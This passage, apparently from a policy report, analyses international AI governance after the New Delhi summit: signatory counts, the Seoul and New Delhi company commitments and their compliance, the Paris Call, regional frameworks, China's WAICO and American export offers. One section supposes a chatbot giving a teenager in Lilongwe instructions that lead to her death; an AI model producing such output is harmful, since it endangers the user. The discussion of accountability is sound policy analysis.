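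- By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which made 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The official list from India’s Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries. They are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The South Centre's figure of 92 countries includes two organisations, so the correct number of countries is 90. Singh and colleagues add the two organisations to the 92, which counts them twice.

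About 40 of the 90 countries that signed are developing countries by the World Bank's classification, and ten were on the UN's list of least developed countries at the time. Twelve are African, compared with three at Bletchley. Developing countries are better represented than they were at Bletchley, but roughly two-thirds of them did not sign. Nigeria and Türkiye signed at Bletchley but are not among the 90.

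Research ICT Africa puts the Global South's share of signatories much higher, at 75 percent, and the Global North's at 35 percent. These shares add up to 110 percent. The 75 percent figure also can't be right on any usual definition of the Global South, because 36 of the 90 countries are European.

### What the New Delhi text commits anyone to

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. It is fairly short, yet the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible for inclusion, and of "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks for accountability. The text doesn't mention human rights. It also has no deadline, no sum of money and no way of checking progress, so it falls short on nearly all of the five questions for testing a pledge.

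The official text does not commit the signatories to formally adopting frameworks for interoperable, sovereign AI, although Research ICT Africa says they made that commitment. Research ICT Africa's later judgement that the governance commitments were "minimal and operationally thin" is more accurate.

Most of the work went into separate products, which the signatories mostly "take note of", a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without committing to it.

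| Product | What it is | Responsible party named in the declaration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Principles on access to computing power, data and models | None | None |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Platform for copying successful uses of AI | None | None |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and advice | None | None |
| Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research bodies | Participating institutions | None |
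| Platform for social empowerment | Exchange of knowledge about adopting AI | None | None |
| Principles and playbook on skills | Guidance documents | None | None |
| Principles and playbook on resilient, efficient AI | Guidance documents | None | None |

Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the charter, far fewer than signed the declaration, although both are non-binding. The guidance documents were finished by the end of the summit. The platforms are harder to judge. In March 2026 Hickok and colleagues wrote that many of the initiatives were still at an early stage. A month later Singh and colleagues asked whether the Impact Commons might become one of the many well-meant international platforms that few people use. It is unclear whether, by late 2026, any ministry had changed what it does because of one of these platforms.

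The Trusted AI Commons could matter most for safety. The health ministry with the triage tool might find a test there and adapt it, saving months of work. But a library of tests needs someone to correct mistakes, add languages and remove tests that newer models have made obsolete, and the declaration doesn't assign that job to anyone.

The UN Dialogue produced a non-binding summary, which could not turn the summit's principles into enforceable global standards. Some people had hoped the UN would make them enforceable, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) predicted that the Dialogue would determine whether that happened.

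### What civil society gained in New Delhi

Researchers and campaigners from developing countries had more opportunities to take part in the New Delhi summit than in the earlier ones. India set up expert groups beforehand, accredited events by outside organisations, put civil society sessions on the main programme and let members of the public attend. The Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes one of the largest official satellite events, which emphasised speakers from the Global South and drew more than 400 people, including officials, company representatives and academics.

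The organisers did not admit civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present. Hickok and colleagues, who helped to run the satellite event, write that the terms of inclusion "weren’t negotiated; they were granted". They found no clear way for points made in sessions to reach the people drafting the declaration.

They have an interest in a larger role for groups like their own, but their complaint is specific and is consistent with what the declaration says. The declaration leaves out human rights, a central concern for many of these groups. Research ICT Africa wanted the safety agenda to cover harms that its region already faces, such as targeted hate, discrimination and interference in elections, but the declaration also leaves these out.

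Even the access India granted may not last, because future hosts don't have to keep India's arrangements. The next summit is in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates has said it will host the one after. Hickok and colleagues expect fewer people from developing countries to come to Geneva unless someone makes a deliberate effort to bring them.

### Did New Delhi widen the agenda or weaken it?

The South Centre holds that the New Delhi summit showed how the concerns of developing countries can be central to global work on AI. Singh and colleagues think the summit established development as a legitimate basis for international cooperation on AI, rather than a secondary matter to take up after safety. On this reading, the earlier summits were narrow because they dealt with dangers from models that a few companies build and neglected the reasons most countries care about AI.

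The other reading is based on the loss of references to AI safety, which fell from 15 at Bletchley to none in New Delhi. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, also observes that safety was not a core theme. Singh and colleagues report that the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration has a Trusted AI Commons that seems to be the same project, so "safety" was probably dropped between the working group's proposal and the final text.

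Counting words is a crude test, since a text can mention safety often and require nothing. The New Delhi declaration's section on secure and trusted AI covers some of the same topics, but it refers only to deepening the understanding of "potential security aspects" and does not mention loss of control or tests before release. The summit programme did include safety. An Indian government note, NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, describes a session in which ministers and safety experts discussed how developing economies could shape standards together.

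The number of mentions had already dropped by more than half in Paris, so developing countries did not start this decline. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, where a text without the word "safety" was probably easier for it to accept. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had rejected the Paris statement for doing too little about national security, and the New Delhi statement does hardly more.

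Both readings seem partly right. The agenda widened, and most of what India added was overdue. But adding it did not require dropping severe risks, which would affect people in Dhaka as surely as those in London. The summit also did little to turn the wider agenda into obligations. Fortune (2026) called the week big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments", which applies to access as much as to safety.

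### The Seoul company commitments

Companies made the most detailed promises. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and a few more joined later. Nine of the sixteen were American, and China's Zhipu AI was the only one from a developing country. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, groups the promises under three outcomes.

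The first outcome requires a company to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training. The company must also set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. It promises not to develop or release the model if it can't. The second outcome is internal accountability, with named roles and enough resources. The third is openness to outsiders, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

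The last of these matters a great deal for developing countries. Companies agreed to share more detailed information with trusted parties, "including their respective home governments", which for most of the sixteen means the US government. A Kenyan regulator gets only what a company publishes, unless the company decides to trust it with more.

These promises are good by the standards of summit texts. They name who must act, and they gave each company until the Paris summit to publish its safety framework. However, they let the companies set their own thresholds and assigned nobody to check compliance.

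Only six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments by the deadline, according to the civil society count in the ITU's report. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those with a published framework. Zhipu and the French company Mistral AI had none. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened, but the draft covered only unspecified future models. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months, missed that date without public comment, and published one in August 2025.

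Most of this describes the situation in February 2025 and is little guide to late 2026. California's law now covers the largest developers, so the remaining questions about them are whether their frameworks are any good and whether they follow them.

### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

The best-known accusation concerns Google, which released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and the lack of detail about which outside bodies had tested the model.

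Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had earlier described the first release as experimental. The commitments don't specify how soon after a release a company must publish, which makes a formal breach hard to prove. But people worldwide were using the model during those three weeks, and the experimental label didn't protect them.

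OpenAI faced a similar complaint in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. The company said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This may well have been true, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time.

In both cases the company decided for itself whether the promise applied. The critics were mostly in Britain, where a national institute had tested some of the models and journalists could get an answer from a press office. If a member of parliament in Malawi sent the same letter, the company would have less reason to reply.

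### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers in the United States made a broader check in 2025, of an earlier set of promises. Sixteen companies, including Apple, Nvidia and most of the large American developers, had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House from July 2023 onwards. The researchers turned each commitment into specific items to look for in public documents, and scored each company as a percentage.

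The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company has good reasons not to publish how it secures its model weights, so a zero may reflect caution about disclosure. The results are also dated, because the companies have released many models since then and the administration that received the commitments has left office. The method is still useful, and a university anywhere could copy it at little cost. None of the eight commitments was made specifically to developing countries, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model is safe in a language such as Kiswahili.

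The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their general safety practices. In 2025 no company got more than a C+. The grades don't measure whether companies kept their pledges, because a company that promised little can keep every promise and still get a poor mark.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of them: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Singh and colleagues add Amazon. At least four signatories are therefore from a developing country, compared with one at the Seoul summit.

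The first of the two commitments is to study how people use AI in practice and publish anonymised, combined results, which could help governments see how AI affects jobs and skills. The second is to improve how companies evaluate their systems in different languages, cultures and settings, especially underrepresented ones. Neither repeats or extends the Seoul promises on severe risks.

The commitment on usage is the easier one to check. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the companies are to publish their results by the next summit, so the commitment is not due until 2027. Some of them were already doing this. Anthropic began publishing reports on how people use its models in February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September, so a company could meet the commitment by continuing as before. A fair test would be whether the new reports cover countries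 that the old ones left out, in enough detail for a labour ministry in Ghana or Nepal to use.

In their commitment on languages, the companies did not specify a number of languages, a minimum quality or a date. In November 2025 OpenAI released a useful set of test questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, written with Indian experts, but this came before the commitment and so cannot count as a result of it. The thirteen companies seem to have published no joint report on multilingual testing by late 2026, and it is unclear how much most of them have done separately.

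The promise also mixes two kinds of test, one for safety and one for effectiveness. DGA Group takes it to mean that safety testing will extend to more languages, while the South Centre describes the aim as making AI effective across languages and cultures. A model that explains crop diseases well in Telugu may still be easier to trick into giving dangerous help in Telugu than in English. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model had become more effective in other languages without testing its safety in them.

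A company could give good evidence that it kept its pledge on a single page showing, for each language, how many prompts it used, how many native speakers judged the answers, and how often the safeguards failed compared with English. A method already exists, because the Evaluation Network has published such figures for ten languages.

### Holding a company to account from a country where it has no office

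Suppose a chatbot made in California gives a teenager in Lilongwe instructions that lead to her death. The company has no staff, bank account or servers in Malawi, and it never signed anything with the Malawian government. Her family and the government have a few possible ways to seek redress.

Claims against foreign technology companies can start in domestic courts, and Kenya's have gone furthest in allowing them. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta there, although Meta had argued that it did no business in the country. In April 2025 the High Court agreed to hear a case about Facebook's algorithms, which the claimants say promoted hatred during the war in northern Ethiopia. Meta had objected that it was not registered in Kenya. These rulings decide only that the courts may hear the cases, and they concern a social network, but the same reasoning could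 apply to an AI developer.

A Malawian court can order a company to pay, but if the company has no assets in Malawi to seize, the family has to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, which takes money and American lawyers. The family could instead sue in the United States from the start, but the company may argue that Malawi is the proper place for the trial.

Breaking a public promise can itself be illegal. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, and it can cover conduct in the United States that harms people abroad. A foreign regulator can ask the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, to bring a case, but the commission decides whether to do so.

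Governments can also require foreign AI companies to have a local representative who receives complaints. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe before they sell there, and a developing country could copy this rule in a few lines of legislation. A company might ignore the rule or leave the country, as with other rules in small markets, but this would be less likely if a whole region adopted it.

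The easiest way for a government to hold an AI company to its public promises is through a purchase contract. When a ministry buys an AI product, it can write those promises into the terms, ask for test results in local languages and withhold part of the payment until the results arrive. The contract makes the promises binding even if they were originally voluntary. However, it protects only people who use what the government buys, and the teenager in the example was probably using a free app.

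### The Paris Call of November 2026

France hosted a further meeting, outside the summit series, on 9 November 2026 at the Élysée Palace and by video. It ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a joint declaration by governments, companies and research groups.

The lists of signatories differ. On the day itself, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and noted that the text was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of countries to nine. It also listed nine companies instead of ten, omitting Japan's Sakana AI without explanation.

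None of the first six countries was a developing country. When the number reached nine, Sierra Leone was the only one. It is among the least developed countries, and its president, Julius Maada Bio, has demanded a greater African voice in AI governance, according to the Office of the President (*Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*). India, Kenya and Brazil, which France had involved in the G7 summit that June, are on neither list.

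OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, while Google and Meta did not. China and the United States did not sign either, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The countries that signed therefore have direct authority over only a few of the frontier AI companies.

Some of the pledges go further than the Seoul commitments. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All sides agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold test tools and results. The repository might help ministries that can't afford to test frontier models themselves.

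Other parts are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but it is not clear who decides what is appropriate. Governments recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This is close to the problem of the family in Lilongwe, but the governments do not promise to pass such laws, and the Malawian government was not present to ask for them.

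The Paris Call sets no deadlines, so nobody will be able to show that a signatory is late with the repository or the common evaluation framework. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, which is why outsiders could say in February 2025 which companies had missed it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. The Call also doesn't mention developing countries. The nearest it comes is a hope that the Evaluation Network can make methods and results more accessible "to countries across different regions", but it provides no money to translate them or to train anyone to use them.

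## Regional bodies, coalitions and the offers of the United States and China

Each country spends less on translating safety tests and training people to use them when several countries share the work. Small states can also get more attention from large governments and companies if they act as a group. They mainly act together by agreeing on a common text, pooling computers and experts, sharing test results, or buying as a single customer.

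### Agreeing on a common text

African states hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. If they agree on a position before negotiations start, other governments have to deal with it, and one delegate can speak for countries that couldn't afford to send anyone. The group needs a secretariat to write drafts, enough time for each government to comment, and a clear mandate for its negotiator. Without a mandate, the negotiator can't give up one part of the agreed text in exchange for another.

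Joint texts are usually weakest where members disagree. The Group of 77, for example, said nothing about human rights in Geneva. Members can also act differently after agreeing to a text. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) reports that in July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN to stay at its centre. Within 13 months, seven BRICS members had signed up to a new AI organisation outside the UN. They can argue that it will support the UN's work, but small ministries will still have one more body to follow.

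### Pooling computers and experts

South Africa owns a public supercomputing centre and lets researchers from across southern Africa use it. A researcher in Lesotho needs only an internet connection and computing time, while South Africa handles the chips, cooling and repairs. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, suggest that smaller economies could share machines in this way instead of each building their own.

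Partners in a shared computer have to agree in advance on who pays and who gets time when demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise the host's own researchers will probably come first. Privacy law can also stop a hospital from sending patient records across a border, even if the computing is free. Experts are harder to share than machines, because every member may want the same few people in the week before a summit.

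Brazil's government also owns the country's main research supercomputer, Santos Dumont, and mostly gives time on it to academics. The supercomputer depends on chips and technical support from foreign companies, including Nvidia. Yao et al. put the budget of the national AI plan at 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years. The plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. It is unclear how many have produced anything a ministry can use.

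India separates owning the chips from deciding who uses them. Private firms bid to supply and run the hardware, and the government pays for access and sets the terms. When Sharma and Munga described the scheme in February 2026, it had about 18,000 chips. Researchers and start-ups got subsidies of up to 40 percent, and start-ups building foundation models paid nothing, but companies had to give the government a stake of about 2 to 4 percent. Several small countries could copy the arrangement together, but none could easily do so alone, since India has a large budget and more bargaining power with suppliers.

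Countries can also pool data. More than 30 institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean have contributed to LatAm-GPT, a regional language model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates. Each institution keeps control of its data and licenses it for agreed uses, such as training and testing models. The partners have collected more than eight terabytes this way, including text in Indigenous languages such as Quechua and Mapudungun. This takes longer than copying text from the web, but the contributors know what they have agreed to. It isn't clear yet whether the model will perform well enough that people choose it over commercial ones.

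Chatham House also points to an African "AI factory" (a data centre built for AI work) that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies. Local-currency prices help a ministry whose budget is in kwacha, because a fall in the currency doesn't immediately raise its bill. But the operator buys its chips in dollars, so it will probably have to raise prices eventually.

Earlier cooperation among developing countries had mixed results, which Sharma and Munga trace partly to its design. From the 1970s, Brazil shared farming methods from its savannah with countries including Ghana, Mozambique and Senegal. Yields improved in some places, but the methods sometimes damaged soil and strained water supplies, and farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to develop versions that used less water. India later linked its universities and hospitals to African ones for remote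 teaching and medicine, but the project was delayed and it was unclear who was responsible for what. Such confusion would be an even bigger problem in an AI project, because somebody has to keep the system working each time the underlying model changes.

### Sharing test results

The trial of the AI triage tool, described earlier, needed doctors to review about 200 urgent cases. Four countries could each review 50. They could also share test questions. For example, people speak Chichewa in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, so one good set could serve all three.

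An average can hide a serious problem, however. Suppose the tool misses 5 percent of urgent cases in three of the countries and 20 percent in the fourth. The combined result is

(5 + 5 + 5 + 20) ÷ 4 = 8.75 percent.

The group would think its tool was mediocre, when it was acceptable in three countries and dangerous in the fourth. Each country should therefore publish its own figure as well. Fifty cases give only a rough estimate, but ten missed patients where the ministry expected two or three would be hard to overlook.

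Results are comparable only if everyone tests the same version of the product and counts failures in the same way. The exchange can also break down because a supplier's contract forbids publication, or because a minister who has just launched the tool does not want neighbouring countries to see how badly it performed.

### Buying as one customer

Vaccines offer the best precedent for group purchasing. Since the late 1970s, governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. The fund adds up what they need, negotiates with manufacturers and charges every country the same price for a given product, so a small island pays no more than Brazil.

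Group buying works when members want the same product, forecast their needs honestly and pay on time. AI tools meet the first condition less well than vaccines do, because hospitals in different countries have different languages, records and laws. The World Health Organization also checks the quality of vaccines before UN agencies buy them, but no equivalent body checks triage tools. An AI purchasing group would have to do its own testing before buying.

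The group also has to stay together. If a supplier persuades the largest member to leave by offering it a private discount, the others have much less to bargain with. Some groups are too small even when everyone stays. Mottley wants buyers to be able to shut off a model in an emergency, but the full members of the Caribbean Community have fewer than 20 million people between them, more than half of them in Haiti. The African Union's members have about as many people as India, but they don't buy software together.

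### Three regional frameworks

The African Union, a body of 55 states, endorsed its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Ghana in July 2024. It covers the use of AI for development, skills and infrastructure, risk, work with industry, and cooperation between countries. Okolo and Raji describe its four categories of risk:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water
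- system-level risks, such as bias, discrimination and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity

This list covers harms that many safety discussions in rich countries neglect, but none of its four categories deals directly with loss of control over advanced AI or its use to build weapons.

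The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, mainly for companies that develop or use AI. Its principles include safety, security, fairness and accountability, and it helps companies decide how closely people should supervise a system. A 2025 supplement on generative AI added advice on testing and incident reporting. Of the three regional efforts, ASEAN's comes closest to the practical work of AI safety, but both documents are voluntary.

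The Latin American process began in Santiago in October 2023, when about 20 governments signed a declaration on ethical AI at a meeting organised by Chile, UNESCO and the region's development bank. They listed safety among their principles, along with fairness, privacy and gender equality, and started work on a regional council. At a second ministerial meeting, in Montevideo in 2024, governments adopted a roadmap.

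None of the three is binding. They also do poorly on the five questions for testing a pledge:

| Question | African Union | ASEAN | Santiago process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Member states and African Union bodies | Mainly companies | Governments |
| What must they do? | Write strategies, build skills and infrastructure | Follow suggested practices | Cooperate and set up a regional council |
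| By when? | In phases up to 2030 | No date | Some dates in the later roadmap |
| Who checks? | Mainly the African Union itself | The companies themselves | The governments themselves |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Evidence of implementation is thin in all three regions, and some of it predates the frameworks. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with a strategy or draft policy in July 2025. At least five of them (Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had one before the African Union did. Kenya and Nigeria have had AI bills before their parliaments, but those bills date from 2023. The Nigerian bill requires risk assessments but does not divide AI systems into levels of risk, so a regulator would have little guidance on which systems to examine first.

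ASEAN's voluntary guide drew heavily on an earlier Singaporean framework, so Singapore was already following much of the advice. Vietnam has gone furthest towards binding rules, with an AI law that took effect in March 2026. The law sorts systems by risk and imposes duties on companies, so it resembles the EU's AI Act more than ASEAN's guide. In Latin America, Peru passed an AI law three months before the Santiago meeting.

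A G7 researcher might still score these regions highly, since their governments have done many relevant things. But a rule or testing team that exists because of one of the frameworks is much harder to find. The frameworks may have helped in less visible ways, for example by giving an official in Lusaka a text to copy from or an argument to take to the finance ministry.

### Minimum interoperability by 2027

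Costa Rica's proposal at the UN Dialogue would connect such frameworks without replacing them. This connection is needed because the UN Panel's preliminary report, according to Chatham House, describes more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide.

Incident reports are probably the easiest place to start. Suppose hospitals in Malawi and Zambia each report that a triage tool failed to recognise severe malaria. If both reports give the product, its version, the language and the harm, an official can see whether the same update caused both failures. If Zambia's form leaves out the version, the official may have to ask the company.

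Common risk classes will be harder to agree on. The EU sorts AI systems by how serious the risk is (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal), while the African Union's four categories describe the kind of harm. A tool that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" in the EU, but in the African scheme it could involve both system-level risks, through bias, and structural risks, through its effect on employment. No table can convert one scheme into the other, so countries would have to add a shared measure of severity, which means agreeing on which harms are worst.

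Chatham House adds that badly designed arrangements could fragment governance further. It wants regulators to work with companies on shared benchmarks and reporting. Companies would bring useful expertise, but they have an interest in benchmarks that their products already pass. Small states would need their own testers in those talks.

The proposal has a deadline but no government or office responsible for meeting it. As of December 2026, no group of countries appears to have adopted a common incident form or set of risk classes because of it. Three or four neighbouring countries could start with a one-page form, which would need no treaty and very little money.

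### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed this body, known as WAICO, in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the total had reached 38, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in a Xinhua report.

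WAICO's first 37 members include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam. Neither India nor any G7 country is among them. Eleven of the 37 were least developed countries when they signed, compared with ten of the 90 countries behind the AI summit's New Delhi Declaration.

In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The true share is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

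WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions and can admit observers and set up working groups, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC's summary of the agreement does not give the voting rule, which will largely determine how much influence membership brings. If the Council works by consensus, any member, from Lesotho to China, can block a decision. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, the smaller members could in principle outvote China. If votes are weighted by financial contribution, China would probably have control.

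Signing the agreement is also only an early step. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. The ministry's spokesman said the organisation was still being set up. SESEC had earlier reported that the organisation's leadership and governance were not final.

WAICO's founding agreement includes safety among its aims. But the three priorities that SESEC lists are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN, none of which is specifically about safety. A matching service could help a health ministry find a triage tool. It could also become a sales channel for Chinese companies, especially if the ministry has nobody to test what they offer.

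President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The pledge has a number, a deadline and a responsible government, which most summit texts lack. If China spread the places evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year. That could be a big help to Malawi's digital ministry but would hardly matter to Indonesia. China doesn't appear to have published how many people it has trained under the pledge or what the courses teach.

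Yao et al., who work at Fudan University in Shanghai and strongly support China's approach, argue that good cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and short courses, and should leave a country with its own data governance, language models and safety tests. This is a useful standard for judging China's approach, but China has yet to show that the training places or WAICO will meet it.

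### Open models and the dependence they leave

China's most tangible contribution so far is its companies' open-weight models. If a health ministry builds its triage tool on one of them and keeps a copy, nobody else can withdraw the model, raise its price or change it. The main safety drawback is that anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards.

The ministry still needs chips, engineers and security fixes, and the company may stop publishing its newer models. Yao et al. describe Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a complete "sovereign" AI system, but they also report that one Malaysian company uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek models, and that the national platform uses adapted models from Z.ai. Both DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese companies. Malaysia may control its data and decide who uses the system, but it would probably need Chinese suppliers for replacement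 chips.

Most leading American companies sell access to closed models that run on their own or their partners' servers. A ministry that chooses one needs fewer engineers, and the developer handles security and updates. But the ministry also gives the developer, and indirectly the American government, the power to cut off its access. American companies also publish open models, such as Google's Gemma 2, so the contrast with China is only partial.

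### American exports and Pax Silica

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House called for American companies to sell complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order that month told the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies propose such packages and the government helps with finance and diplomacy.

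A package could save a small country a lot of work, because one supplier would be responsible for making the parts work together. But switching suppliers could then be very expensive, since the country might have to replace its chips, software and staff training at once. The ministry should at least keep its data, test questions and records in a form that another supplier can use.

The largest approvals have gone to rich buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It is unclear whether any low-income country has received a full package through the export programme.

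Pax Silica is a group of states that the United States brought together in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. Almost all the early members were rich countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. In February 2026, India became the first developing country to join. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, was not an early member, although it has cited its minerals as one reason it should have a say in AI governance.

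A more reliable supply of chips could eventually lower prices for everyone. But Pax Silica doesn't train testers or help countries write safety rules, and its main benefits so far seem to be closer ties and easier investment among members. Joining might bring investment to a poor country with minerals, but it could also discourage Chinese buyers.

The United States combines its offer with opposition to UN-led governance, which it expressed most clearly by voting against the UN Panel. Several members of Pax Silica voted for the Panel, so buying American technology or joining an American group evidently doesn't oblige a government to vote with the United States.

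### Welcoming the competition and fearing the choice

Some governments see the rivalry as an opportunity. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Evaluation Network, where it works with American and British testers. Brazil has joined WAICO, though its main research supercomputer relies on American chips. A country with a large market or useful minerals can ask each side to improve on the other's offer.

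Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI. Adding a second supplier doesn't remove this concern, because a ministry that can choose freely before it signs a contract may have very little choice five years later.

Others fear that they will have to take sides. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, warned in 2018 that ASEAN's members might one day have to choose between the United States and China, and said he hoped it would not happen soon. Yao et al. write that export controls, technology alliances and diverging standards in AI can leave smaller countries with less room to set their own policies. They mainly mean American policy, but WAICO could have the same effect if it promoted only Chinese standards.

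Malaysia has already felt this pressure. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a project that used Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and the White House's AI adviser publicly cited it as a warning about China's reach. The ministry soon withdrew the remarks and distanced the government from the project. Malaysia still signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, which suggests that a middle-sized country can keep ties with both sides, though perhaps not always openly.

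Very small or poor states have less to bargain with. Lesotho has about 2.3 million people, and American and Chinese companies have little reason to compete for its business. Its government would probably gain more from working with other southern African countries to test whichever product is cheapest than from playing Washington and Beijing off against each other.
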